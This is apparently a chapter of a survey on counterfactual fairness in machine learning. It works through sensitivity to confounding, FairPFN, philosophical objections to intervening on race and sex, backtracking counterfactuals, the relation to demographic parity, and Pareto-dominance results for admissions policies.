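A designer may be fairly confident about the arrows in the causal graph but worry that something unrecorded affects several features at once. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) measure how unfair a predictor could become in that case. In their law-school model, race affects earlier grades, G, and the LSAT score, L, and the grades also affect the LSAT score. G and L each have an error term, and the designer's working model assumes that the two errors are independent.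 A hidden common cause would give the errors some correlation p, which the designer cannot estimate from the data.

1. Fit the working model and train a predictor f on its estimated errors, ε̂.
2. Choose a value of p and fit a second model in which the errors have that correlation.
3. Treat the second model as the truth and use it to generate each student's scores under another race.
4. Pass these scores through the working model to get new error estimates, ε̂′, and compute the average of (f(ε̂) − f(ε̂′))² over all students.

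The designer repeats this for a range of correlations p, then asks experts whether the value at which unfairness becomes unacceptable is plausible. With more than two features, there are too many combinations of correlations to try, so an optimiser searches for the worst one within a chosen limit.

For the law-school data, unfairness jumped when p moved away from zero, stayed roughly level between 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. The curve was similar for a survey of British health-service staff, where the task was to predict their health from their satisfaction with their job, manager and organisation, with race as the protected attribute. In both cases the fair predictor scored better than ordinary predictors at every level of confounding.

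That comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because Kilbertus and colleagues scored the ordinary predictors by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, not by how much those predictions changed with race. A constant prediction is perfectly fair, but would count as unfair by that measure.

There is also reason to doubt that this kind of confounding causes the unfairness. Suppose G = A + U_G and L = G + A + U_L, and a hidden cause makes U_L = 0.5U_G + V, where V is independent noise. Since U_G = G − A, the second equation becomes

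L = 1.5G + 0.5A + V.

The working model therefore overestimates the effect of grades and underestimates the direct effect of race. But these mistakes cancel when A changes from 0 to 1. G rises by 1 and L by 2, and the rise in L under the working model is also 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. Its error estimates therefore stay the same, and so does the prediction. The same argument works for curved equations if the errors are jointly normal and the fitted equation for L includes linear terms in G and A. Much of the measured unfairness may therefore come from imperfect fitting, which Kilbertus and colleagues suspect caused the initial jump.

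A hidden common cause of A and a feature is more dangerous, and these tests do not include one. In the two experts' example, suppose such a cause leads the designer to fit X = 2A + U when A really adds only one point. Someone with A = 1 and X = 4 has an estimated error of 2. With A = 0, this person would have scored 3 and had an estimated error of 3. A predictor that relies on the estimated error is then counterfactually unfair to everyone.

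### FairPFN and its built-in assumptions

Some researchers try to avoid specifying a causal graph. Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, flag features that are easier to predict when A is known, then use a declared policy to determine which of them may influence decisions. They do not claim that this test identifies causes, and it could flag a cause of A as readily as an effect.

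In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) instead trained a neural network on about 1.5 million artificial causal models. For each model, a program generates a data set in which A affects the features and the outcome, then deletes the arrows out of A and regenerates the outcomes with everything else unchanged. The network learns to predict these new outcomes from the original, biased data. To use it on a real problem, a designer supplies a data set and specifies which column is A, and the network makes predictions without further training.

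The first tests used 600 artificial data sets covering six kinds of bias. On 40% of them, no competing method was both fairer and more accurate than FairPFN, although some competitors had access to the true causal quantities. FairPFN did worst on small data sets, especially those with fewer than 250 rows.

On the law-school data and American census records, the average effect of race on FairPFN's predicted probabilities was below 0.01. No law student's prediction changed by more than 0.05. For the census records, Robertson and colleagues give the largest change as 0.2 in their main text but 0.75 in an appendix, so race may still have greatly changed some people's predictions. They calculated all these effects from causal graphs that they had assumed, so the evidence that FairPFN is fair still depends on those graphs, even though the network itself doesn't need one.

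The assumptions are now in the program that generates FairPFN's training data. Every artificial model has normally distributed noise and a single protected attribute, A, with two possible values and no causes. When A had causes, or when there were several protected attributes, FairPFN behaved like an ordinary classifier. In the law-school test, it removed the effect of race but made the predictions more strongly correlated with sex.

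The network approximates an average over causal models φ. For a person with features x and a data set D, this average is

p(y_fair | x, D) ∝ ∫ p(y_fair | x, φ) p(D | φ) p(φ) dφ,

where y_fair is the outcome without A's influence, p(D | φ) measures how well a model fits the data and p(φ) is how often the program generates it. Russell and colleagues' objection to averaging applies here too, since the result need not be fair under any particular model. If two models fit the data equally well, as the two coin models do, their relative weight depends entirely on p(φ), which Robertson and colleagues fixed when they wrote the program.

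## What it means to change someone's race or sex

Every causal model so far, including those used to train FairPFN, assumes that a person's protected attribute, A, can be switched while their background variables, U, stay the same. Some philosophers, lawyers and statisticians doubt that race and sex can be switched this way. If a Black law student had been white, she might have grown up in a different neighbourhood, attended a different school and been treated differently by teachers and police. If race consists partly of such experiences, it is not obvious that the white student in the comparison is the same person.

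### Is there a same person to compare?

The statistician Paul Holland raised an early version of this objection in 1986. He held that a cause must be something an experimenter could, at least in principle, do to a person, a view often summarized as "No causation without manipulation". In his view, a person's attributes cannot be causes, because someone whose attribute changed would "no longer be the same unit".

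*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) illustrates the problem with a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy wore white make-up to see how New York treats a white man. The make-up changed what strangers saw. But if Murphy had been white from birth, his education, speech and humour might have been different too. A statistician who wants to isolate the effect of race can't simply hold these things fixed, because race helped to produce them.

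This difficulty is less serious for Definition 5 than for studies that hold a person's other characteristics fixed. The definition recalculates everything that A causes, as though the change had happened at birth, and holds only U fixed. In the Level 2 law-school model, a student and her counterpart of another race have the same level of knowledge but different grades. However, the more of a person's life race affects, the less remains in U to make the counterpart the same person. If race also affects what students know, the model needs a deeper background variable, such as aptitude at birth, which is even harder to infer from grades.

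Kohler-Hausmann's main objection starts from the constructivist view that people created racial categories through slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation. On this view, skin colour and names are signs of membership in these categories, and they matter because of that history. A model that changes a person's race and nothing else therefore reduces race to its signs. This objection does not depend on whether anyone can change a person's race.

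### Causes and parts

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct a similar objection at causal graphs. Structural causal models assume modularity, meaning that one can change any equation without altering the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this makes no sense when one variable partly constitutes another. Sunday Mass, for example, is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, not a cause or effect of it. A model with an arrow between the two implies that all Catholics could go to synagogue on Saturdays instead without changing what being Catholic means or its other effects.

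They think sex is similar. Causal graphs of Berkeley admissions have an arrow from sex to choice of department, but they see the association of maths with men as part of what sex means in our society. If equal numbers of men and women applied to study maths, being a woman would mean something different. They doubt that we can judge whether a university discriminates in our society by how it would treat women in that one.

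They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it isn't wrong in the particular way that sex discrimination is, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If society also steered people with attached earlobes away from maths, the rejections would start to resemble sex discrimination. The patterns that a causal graph treats as effects of sex are therefore what make sex worth treating as a protected attribute.

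This objection is stronger against some counterfactuals than others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one Catholic can skip Mass without changing what Catholicism is. Definition 5 similarly changes one person's sex at a time and leaves society as it is, so the meanings of "woman" and "maths" need not change. It also doesn't need a sharp line between sex and its effects, because whatever goes with sex changes too, whether as an effect or as a part of it. Path-dependent fairness does need that line, since it changes sex while keeping some features fixed. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) points out that path-dependent fairness also still treats race as a variable at the top of a diagram that can be switched on and off.

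Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to diagram what constitutes a social category. The diagrams would help people debate which practices are wrong, but they would not settle the debate without a moral theory.

### Which theory of race does the criterion need?

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, consider which theory of race could make sense of Definition 5. On a biological view, races are natural groups with inherited features such as skin colour and hair texture. Sceptics say no such natural groups exist and conclude that there are no races. Constructivists also reject the biological view, but they think races are real social groups, marked by ancestry and appearance and ranked by power. They want to keep the concept of race to fight injustice.

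Kasirzadeh and Smart argue by elimination. If the sceptics are right, there is no race to change. If the constructivists are right, the meaning of race is tied to the fight against injustice, and one arguably cannot vary race separately from that purpose. That seems to leave only the biological view, which they reject as scientifically outdated and liable to strengthen the associations that injustice created.

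The step about constructivism needs more argument. Citizenship is also a human invention, but we can sensibly ask whether a border guard would have admitted a traveller if the traveller had held a different passport. A constructivist could take a change of race to mean that other people had classified this person differently from birth, with all the consequences of that classification. Those consequences would be very hard to calculate, but the idea is not obviously incoherent. Kasirzadeh and Smart also describe the criterion as keeping everything else about the person the same, whereas Definition 5 keeps only the things that A does not cause.

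Their second argument concerns similarity. In the tradition of the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if X had happened, Y would have happened" is true if Y happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which X happens. Similarity is a vague standard even for simple events. It seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which the button failed would be much more like ours than one in which the war happened.

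Kasirzadeh and Smart apply this to the question of whether Nora, a Latina applicant whom a university rejects, would have got in if she had not been Latina. The answer may depend on whether we take the most similar world to be one in which she has the same grades and went to the same school, or one in which her family's history is also different.

The equations of a structural causal model determine what changes in a counterfactual, so the model does not need to rank possible worlds. But someone has to choose the equations. Pearl suggests that people can agree on counterfactuals because they share a mental model of how the world works. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people in different social positions may have different models. This seems right for race, although much of the disagreement is about which arrows belong in the causal graph. Designers can partly address that by considering several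 models.

Kasirzadeh and Smart list ten kinds of assumption that designers should state and justify when they use these counterfactuals, but do not propose banning them. In Nora's case, the university would have to say what it takes race to be, whom it consulted, what turning race into a variable leaves out, and whether its choices could harm efforts to combat racial injustice.

### Shorthand for many smaller changes

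Kusner and colleagues describe an intervention on race as a "notational shortcut" for several more specific interventions, each of which may be possible even if nobody could carry out all of them together. They think it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, because the claim that unfairness is real depends on plausible causal chains from these attributes to outcomes.

In support, they cite *Race and Sex Are Causes*, a 2014 commentary by Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) count the Glymours among the scholars who hold that physical or ethical obstacles to changing something have no bearing on whether it is a cause. This is a good answer to Holland, since the moon causes tides although nobody can move it. But it does not answer Kohler-Hausmann, whose objection was not about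 practical obstacles. We know what moving the moon would mean and can use physics to predict what would follow, whereas people disagree about what a change of race would include.

The shorthand is therefore only as clear as the list of changes it stands for. Jessica, in *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML*, a post on a statistics blog, quotes an example from Lily Hu about Jamal, a Black student with a grade-point average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. Hu asks which white student, Greg, is the right comparison:

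- Greg attends the same school and has the same 3.7 average.
- Greg attends the same school but has a 3.9, to allow for the average gap between Black and white students there.
- Greg attends a mostly white school nearby and has a 3.82, to allow for the national gap.

If an employer calls back everyone with a GPA of at least 3.8, Jamal's rejection looks fair by the first comparison and unfair by the other two. Definition 5 rules out the first comparison if race affects grades. The choice between the other two depends on whether changing Jamal's race also changes his school. Definition 5 doesn't specify this, so the answer depends on the causal model.

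### What name experiments measure

Some researchers avoid these difficulties by changing only what a decision-maker perceives. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers the same made-up résumés under different names, such as Emily or Lakisha, to suggest applicants of different races.

James Greiner and Donald Rubin later gave this approach a formal basis. As Kohler-Hausmann explains, they treat the decision-maker, not the applicant, as the person who undergoes the change. The change occurs when an employer learns the applicant's race, after the applicant's schooling is settled. An experimenter can make that change without altering anyone's life history. Kusner and colleagues regard such experiments as interventions on one aspect of race, "race perception".

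However, the effect of perceived race on an employer differs from the effect of race on schooling. Suppose members of the group with A = 1 attend worse schools, which lowers their exam scores by six points, so that X = U − 6A. The table compares two predictors.

| Prediction | Change if only the perceived group changes | Change under Definition 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ŷ = X | 0 | 6 |
| Ŷ = X + 6A | 6 | 0 |

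A name experiment keeps the exam score fixed, so it would show no effect of group membership in the first predictor and a large effect in the second. Definition 5 recalculates the score when group membership changes, so under it the first predictor shows an effect and the second shows none. Name experiments can show that employers respond to perceived race, but they provide no evidence for the law-school model's assumptions about grades and exam scores.

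American courts may also mean the narrower comparison. Another essay in Phenomenal World (2019) notes that Pearl supports his causal account of discrimination with a test from an employment case. The test is whether the employer would have treated someone of another race the same way in otherwise identical circumstances. Read literally, it would count against the second predictor, which satisfies Definition 5.

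Even perceived race may not be a single thing that an experimenter can isolate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) consider a prosecutor who learns an arrestee's race and then forms beliefs about the arrestee's income or criminal record because of it. A study that holds these beliefs constant removes part of the effect of perceiving race. This may be justified, for instance if discrimination means treating people with the same criminal record differently. But that is a moral judgement about which similarities entitle people to equal treatment, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann complain that researchers often present it as a technical matter.

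Neither paper dismisses experiments of this kind. Kohler-Hausmann thinks they can provide evidence of discrimination because most people believe applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment. That evidence does not depend on whether the names isolate the effect of race.

### Changing the starting conditions instead

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024), Bynum, Loftus (a co-author of the 2017 paper) and Stoyanovich propose using backtracking counterfactuals, which do not require changing anyone's race. These keep every equation in the causal model and change the background variables instead. The aim is to find what would explain a different decision for a person who remains in the same group. Because the method replaces no equations, it does not need modularity.

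1. Infer the person's background variables from their record.
2. Decide which of these the person could change. Redraw those at random from the population, and keep the rest, including group membership.
3. Use the original equations to compute the person's new features and the new decision.
4. Among the redraws that lead to a given decision, examine a chosen set of features, S, that represents opportunity, such as job qualifications.

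A predictor satisfies their criterion of individual equality of counterfactual opportunity if, for every possible decision y*,

P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, Ŷ = y, X = x, A = a) = P(S* | Ŷ* = y*),

where the stars mark redrawn values. The left side describes the qualifications with which this person would receive the decision y*, and the right side describes the same thing for the whole population.

Their hiring example shows how the answers can differ. An employer hires everyone in the majority group, A = 1, but hires members of the minority only if they are qualified. Suppose that the groups are equally large and that half of each group is qualified. A qualified minority applicant would also have got the job as a member of the majority, so under Definition 5 the practice is fair to her, although it is unfair to unqualified minority applicants. Under the new criterion, it is unfair to her too, because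 she had to be qualified to get the job. She is qualified in all the redraws in which she is hired, compared with two thirds of hires in the population as a whole.

The two approaches can also disagree about a whole system. Suppose the employer decides each application by tossing a coin, and that three quarters of the majority are qualified but only a quarter of the minority, because of unequal access to training. The coin toss satisfies Definition 5 but fails the new criterion, because a minority applicant is qualified in 25% of the redraws in which she gets the job, compared with 50% for the population.

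Bynum and colleagues found the same pattern in the law-school data. When S included the LSAT score, none of their four predictors met the criterion, not even a random one or one built to satisfy Definition 5. In simulated hiring data with unequal qualifications, they again concluded that fairness would require changing the process that caused the inequality. A designer who considers the inequality acceptable can instead leave that qualification out of S, and a predictor can then easily pass. The designer therefore makes the moral judgement when choosing S rather than when choosing causal paths.

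The new criterion can also miss obvious unfairness, because it compares the qualifications people would have if they got the job without comparing their chances of getting it. Suppose half of each group is qualified, but the employer ignores qualifications and runs a lottery that gives majority applicants a 90% chance and minority applicants a 10% chance. Among the redraws with a job offer, half have a qualified applicant, whichever group the person belongs to, so the lottery passes.

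When S contains only recorded features and everything except group membership can change, the redraws have the same distribution as the real members of the person's group. The criterion then compares groups in the observed data. This avoids the problem of changing someone's race, but a further drawback is that the criterion no longer tests anything specific to the individual.

### Does the criterion capture equality?

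Even if the counterfactual were clear, it would remain an open question whether satisfying Definition 5 is what equality requires. Kohler-Hausmann argues that any test for discrimination relies on a moral theory, often an unstated one, because calling an act discrimination both describes and condemns it. Political philosophers have proposed several ideals that such a theory might include, and Definition 5 does not match any of them exactly.

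Counterfactual fairness (Definition 5) does not guarantee substantive equality of opportunity, which requires that the best-qualified applicants get the jobs and that everyone has had a sufficient chance to become qualified. Suppose the protected attributes, A, are only race and sex, and a flood closes the only school in a region that teaches advanced maths. If the flood affected every group equally, an employer who requires advanced maths can satisfy Definition 5 even though some applicants never had a chance to learn advanced maths.

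The criterion can also forbid something that this ideal allows. For example, a Welsh council might need a receptionist who speaks Welsh and have long offered free classes to everyone. Some applicants might speak the language only because their national origin led them to learn it at home. If national origin is in A, hiring for fluency violates Definition 5, even though everyone had the opportunity to learn. Path-dependent fairness could permit it, but only if someone first decided that this influence of national origin was acceptable.

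Luck egalitarians go further and consider it unfair for anyone to be worse off than others through no choice of their own. A designer might try to satisfy them by putting every unchosen circumstance in A, so that predictions could depend only on people's choices. But circumstances also influence choices, such as how hard someone studies, so there might be little left to base predictions on. The expanded criterion would also forbid a hospital from treating its sickest patients first if they did not choose to be ill, since they would have had to wait if they had been healthier. Yet giving those patients priority can reduce the kind of inequality that luck egalitarians object to.

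## Demographic parity and the cost of the criterion

Demographic parity doesn't require a causal model, so anyone who doubts the models behind Definition 5 has reason to ask what the definition adds to parity. Some researchers have argued that the definition adds almost nothing, and others that it makes decisions worse for nearly everyone.

### When counterfactual fairness implies parity

Lemma 2, in the supplement to the 2017 paper, gives conditions under which a predictor satisfies demographic parity. A and X must determine every background variable the predictor uses, and any recorded features it uses must be independent of A given those variables. Before the lemma, Kusner and colleagues also assume that the background variables are independent of A. The insurance example meets these conditions. The fair predictor recovers 3U exactly, and aggressive driving is equally common in both groups,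 so both groups get the same distribution of predictions.

Parity can fail if the record leaves U uncertain. In the pass-or-fail example, three quarters of the group with A = 1 pass and get a prediction of 2, and the rest get 0. In the group with A = 0, a quarter pass and get 3, and the rest get 1. Both groups average 1.5, but the distributions differ.

Parity can also fail if A and the predictor's inputs share a cause. In the COMPAS audit, race had exactly zero effect on the score under the assumed graph, yet African-American defendants received high scores far more often. For the Berkeley admissions, Bhadane and colleagues proved that counterfactual fairness implies parity if there are no hidden common causes. Under that assumption, a difference between men's and women's admission rates shows that the admissions violate Definition 5.

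### The claim that the two are equivalent

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued that the two criteria imply each other. They assumed that U is independent of A, because nothing in a causal model causes U and, in every model they knew of, nothing causes A either. They also thought fairness requires this independence, since otherwise a person's "worthiness" would depend on race or sex.

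Given the premise, counterfactual fairness implies parity:

P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | A = a′) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′).

The first step averages Definition 5 over everyone in the group. The second uses the independence of U and A, and the third holds because setting A to its actual value changes nothing. Silva accepts this direction for the basic criterion.

For the other direction, Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies parity and declare its output to be the person's background variable, u. They then define a new predictor that returns u. Parity makes u independent of A, and the new predictor's output does not change if A changes while u stays the same.

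The problem arises, for example, when a school admits applicants with high knowledge from one group and applicants with low knowledge from the other. Changing A does not affect anyone's knowledge.

| Applicant | A | Knowledge | Decision | Decision had A been different |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | 0 | High | Admit | Reject |
| Ben | 0 | Low | Reject | Admit |
| Cleo | 1 | High | Reject | Admit |
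| Dan | 1 | Low | Admit | Reject |

Half of each group gets in, so the school satisfies parity, but all four decisions would change if the applicant's group, A, were different. Under Rosenblatt and Witter's construction, Ada and Dan have u = 1 and Ben and Cleo have u = 0, and the school's rule counts as fair because it depends only on u. But Ada's u would have been 0 had she belonged to the other group, so A causes u, and u is not a background variable.

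Rosenblatt and Witter knew that a predictor can satisfy parity and fail Definition 5 when the causal model is already given. Their argument assumes instead that the designer "can build a causal model of our choice". That freedom defeats the purpose of the criterion, because a model chosen to fit the predictor does not describe what would have happened to Ada.

### Silva's counterexample

The school in the table is perverse, but a sensible-looking predictor can have the same fault. Silva supposes that each person has two potential exam scores, X₀ if A = 0 and X₁ if A = 1. The two are jointly normal, with means μ₀ and μ₁, standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, and correlation ρ. A is independent of both. The predictor is

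Ŷ = (X − μ_A)/σ_A,

which measures how far a person is above or below their own group's average. It has a standard normal distribution in both groups, so it satisfies parity.

For someone with A = 0 and a prediction of z, the counterfactual prediction under A = 1 is normally distributed with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². It matches the actual prediction only if ρ = 1. If z = 2 and ρ = 0.5, for instance, the counterfactual prediction has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.87. As with the two coin models, neither the data nor an experiment on A can determine ρ.

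If ρ = 1, everyone would have the same rank in either group, so this predictor is fair. Silva makes the same point with the equation X = A + ε, where the only linear predictors that satisfy parity are functions of X − A, which equals ε. Parity then implies counterfactual fairness, but only because of a strong assumption about the equations. The implication also depends on restricting predictors to linear ones. If ε is symmetric around zero, a predictor that returns ε when A = 0 and −ε when A = 1 also satisfies parity, but changing A reverses its sign.

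Fawkes and Evans proved a general version of this result. For a yes-or-no predictor, passing every independence test that counterfactual fairness implies does not by itself limit how many people's predictions would change if A changed.

Silva's argument itself assumes that there is a fact about ρ that no experiment could discover. The statistician Philip Dawid has called such assumptions metaphysical, a criticism Silva thinks is worth keeping in mind. Someone who agrees with Dawid could accept every step of the counterexample and still see no practical difference between counterfactual fairness and demographic parity. That would be a reason to give up counterfactual fairness, but it would not make the two criteria equivalent.

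*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* gives a more exact relationship between counterfactual fairness and demographic parity. Suppose a student's knowledge can be determined from their record and group, and the counterfactual resamples all other influences on the record. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to parity among people with the same knowledge. The school in the table fails this test because it admits every applicant with high knowledge in one group and none in the other. The test still requires a causal model to infer knowledge.

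*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still relies on the claim that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity, and rejects counterfactual fairness on that basis. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two criteria because only counterfactual fairness compares each applicant with the same applicant of the other sex.

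### What parity can reveal about a causal model

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared methods on the law-school data, using four groups defined by race and sex. Two of the methods enforce parity directly. One standardises an unfair prediction within each group, and the other replaces it with the prediction at the same rank in the whole population. A low p-value in the table is evidence that the groups' predictions differ.

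| Method | RMSE | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All features, no fairness constraint | 0.881 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |
| Level 3 (residuals) | 0.908 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Standardising within groups | 0.919 | 0.98 |
| Matching ranks | 0.921 | 0.998 |
| Level 2 (inferred knowledge) | 0.936 | 0.95 |

Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that the two simple methods beat the causal ones, although Level 3 had a lower error than either. They call Level 3 ostensibly fair but say it violates parity. Silva replies that this confuses the definition with its application to a wrong causal model. That seems right, but it makes the result more damaging to the model. Level 3 assumes that the residuals are independent of race and sex, and the test of independence for the LSAT residuals gave a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Parity cannot show that a predictor is counterfactually fair, but a simple test for parity exposed a false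 assumption here.

The two simple methods also rank the students within each group in the same order as the unfair predictor does, which Rosenblatt and Witter consider important for trust. The causal methods change that order a great deal. Silva answers that we should expect large changes in such noisy data, and asks why a fair predictor should preserve the order of an unfair one.

### Which group criterion fits which bias

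Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, argue that which group fairness criterion matches counterfactual fairness depends on how the data became biased. They assume that nothing causes A and that the link between A and Y is "purely spurious", meaning that once A is known, the features carry no information about Y except through W, the part of them that A does not affect.

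| Source of bias | Example | Matching criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A affects how the outcome is recorded | Police are more likely to pursue crimes by one group | Demographic parity |
| A and the outcome affect who is in the data | Illness and wealth both make a lab test more likely | Equalised odds |
| A and the features affect who is in the data | A bank has records only for people who chose to use it | Calibration |

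Calibration means that among people with the same prediction, the outcome is equally common in every group. The rules for blocked paths explain the matches:

- In the police example, the path is W → crime → recorded crime ← A. The arrows meet at recorded crime and block the path, so W is independent of A, and any predictor based on W satisfies parity.
- In the hospital example, illness and A both have arrows into selection. Every record is of someone selected, which opens the path between W and A, but comparing people with the same illness status blocks it again. A predictor based on W therefore satisfies equalised odds.
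- In the bank example, W and A both affect selection, and W also affects repayment. The only path from A to repayment passes through W, so people with the same W are equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to.

The third match holds for the most accurate score based on W, but not for every predictor. A predictor that gives everybody the same number is counterfactually fair, but it is not calibrated if repayment rates in the bank's records differ between groups.

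Inferring counterfactual fairness from a group criterion also requires faithfulness, the assumption that no causal effects happen to cancel exactly. This rules out the school in the table, where A affects every decision but the effects balance. Faithfulness is plausible for a process that nobody has tuned, but much less plausible when counterfactual fairness is enforced with tools built for group criteria, as Anthis and Veitch propose. Those tools penalise differences between groups, which tends to produce such a balance.

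Their second result concerns accuracy when a designer trains on biased data but will use the predictor on a population without the bias. If the bias comes from selection on the features, the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor in the training data is also the most accurate of all predictors in the new population. The same holds for selection on the outcome, provided the outcome is equally common in both populations. This is not guaranteed if outcomes are recorded wrongly, because the training data do not contain the true outcomes.

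They tested this on American census records, using an artificial protected attribute and adding each bias themselves. When outcomes were recorded wrongly, the fair predictor was right 77.0% of the time on the biased data, compared with 82.8% for an ordinary one. On the unbiased data the fair predictor did better, at 82.0% compared with 80.3%. Its advantage on unbiased data was about one percentage point with selection on the outcome and practically zero with selection on the features.

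### Decisions that everyone would reject

A more serious charge is that the criterion produces bad decisions. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues consider a college with a limited number of places. Its decision-makers value both graduation and diversity, so the value of admitting someone with features x is

P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if in the target group, 0 otherwise),

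where the target group might be one that is underrepresented in higher education. Decision-makers may disagree about λ, as long as it is not negative. An admissions policy is strongly Pareto dominated if all of them would prefer some other policy that fits within the available places.

Suppose 300 people, 100 of them from the target group, apply for 150 places at a college. In each group, half have high scores and an 80% chance of graduating, and half have low scores and a 40% chance. A lottery would admit about 50 target applicants and produce about 90 graduates. The college could instead admit all 50 high-scoring target applicants, one low-scoring target applicant and 99 high-scoring applicants from the other group. That gives 51 target students and about 120 graduates, so the lottery is strongly dominated.

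Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that for almost every distribution of people's actual and counterfactual features, every counterfactually fair policy is strongly dominated. The proof assumes that decision-makers agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on which applicants are worth admitting at all, and that the values they assign vary smoothly, without large numbers of ties. Under these conditions, an undominated policy must use a cut-off for each group. Counterfactual fairness usually imposes more constraints than there are cut-offs to adjust, so the cut-offs could satisfy them all only by an unlikely coincidence.

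A second theorem shows that the criterion sometimes permits only a lottery. The theorem applies if A affects every other feature, and if a person with any given features could have had any other features as a member of another group. Suppose one applicant has an 80% chance of admission and nobody has a higher chance. If that applicant had belonged to the other group, they could have had any score, and under Definition 5 their average chance over those scores must still be 80%. Since nobody's chance is higher, everyone in the other group must have exactly 80%. The same argument then applies to the first group. If the college also records age, and race does not affect age, it may admit people by age but still not by score.

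In the paper's simulated example, there are 100,000 applicants, a third of them from the target group, and places for half. The college sees only race and an exam score. With A = 1 for the target group, E for educational opportunities and K for preparation, the equations are

E = 1 − A + U_E, K = E + U_K, X = 50 + 4E + 4K + EK + 7U_X.

The best counterfactually fair policy is a lottery that admits each applicant with probability 1/2. Other policies would both produce more graduates and admit more students from the target group. The lottery is therefore worse for the target group as a whole, for well-prepared applicants in both groups, and for anyone who wants the college to have more graduates. Some applicants with low scores do better under the lottery, so the theorem does not mean every applicant would be better off without the lottery.

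This result depends heavily on the product EK. Changing A from 0 to 1 lowers E and K by one each, which lowers the score by 7 + E + K, an amount that varies among people with the same score. Without the product, everyone's score would fall by exactly 8. The college could then use cut-offs 8 points apart, which would be counterfactually fair and still select the better-prepared applicants. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this kind of exception but expect it to be rare, since race probably affects scores in complicated ways.

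They recommend including the value of diversity directly in the objective and choosing the policy with the best expected results, though they concede that estimating those results and agreeing on the values would be hard. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms* (2023) suggests another comparison, between each group's graduation rate under a policy and its rate if the college did not exist. Many undominated policies can score perfectly on that measure.

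### Is accuracy the wrong yardstick?

Defenders of counterfactual fairness can reply that accuracy is a poor way to judge a predictor when the outcome is biased. In the lending example, an ordinary predictor scores well partly by reproducing the effects of employers' prejudice. So the fair predictors' slightly higher errors in the law-school study may not be a loss. Anthis and Veitch's experiment supports this reply, since the predictor that did worse on the biased records did better on the true outcomes.

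Their theorem offers less support because it gives no guarantee when the outcomes are wrongly recorded, which is when the reply is most needed. It also does not cover cases where A really affects the outcome, as race does in the law-school models and prejudice does in the lending example. Those cases leave open the earlier question of who should bear the cost of a real difference in risk.

The reply does not answer Nilforoshan and colleagues either. They count students who would graduate, and a student who leaves with debts and no degree has lost something even if unequal schooling is to blame. More importantly, the lottery theorem does not involve an outcome. Replacing graduation with a perfectly unbiased measure of ability would not help, because a lottery would not use that measure either.

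As with bank loans, Silva answers that a decision can combine the fair prediction with other goals, such as a minimum intake from some background. Silva admits that the 2017 paper's abstract blurred the distinction between predictions and decisions. But the reasoning behind the lottery theorem also applies to a numerical prediction based on race and score. Under the same conditions, an exactly fair prediction would be the same for every applicant, so the college couldn't use it to choose between them. To get a useful prediction, the college would have to assume a simpler effect of race on scores or settle for approximate fairness. Even then, once the college adds other goals, applicants can no longer be sure that the decision would have been the same if they had belonged to another group.

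## What fairness means when individuals are connected

The predictors so far use only the applicant's own record. A bank might also use information about an applicant's friends and relatives, since their experiences can affect whether the applicant repays a loan. The prediction may then depend on other people's race or sex as well as the applicant's own. Definition 5 changes one person's protected attribute, A, and researchers who extend it to networks disagree about whose A should change and what else should change as a result.

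### Networks and message passing

A network consists of nodes, which here stand for people, and ties between pairs of them. An adjacency matrix, G, records the ties. It has one row and one column per person, and the entry Gᵢⱼ is 1 if persons i and j have a tie and 0 if they don't. If Alice knows Bob and Bob knows Carol, but Alice and Carol don't know each other, then Alice's row is (0, 1, 0), Bob's is (1, 0, 1) and Carol's is (0, 1, 0).

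A graph neural network turns each person's data into a list of numbers called a representation, from which a simpler model then makes the prediction. The first representation, hᵢ⁽⁰⁾, is just the person's own features. The network then updates everyone's representation in rounds, called layers. Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs*, write round k as

hᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = UPD(hᵢ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, AGG{hⱼ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ : j is a neighbour of i}).

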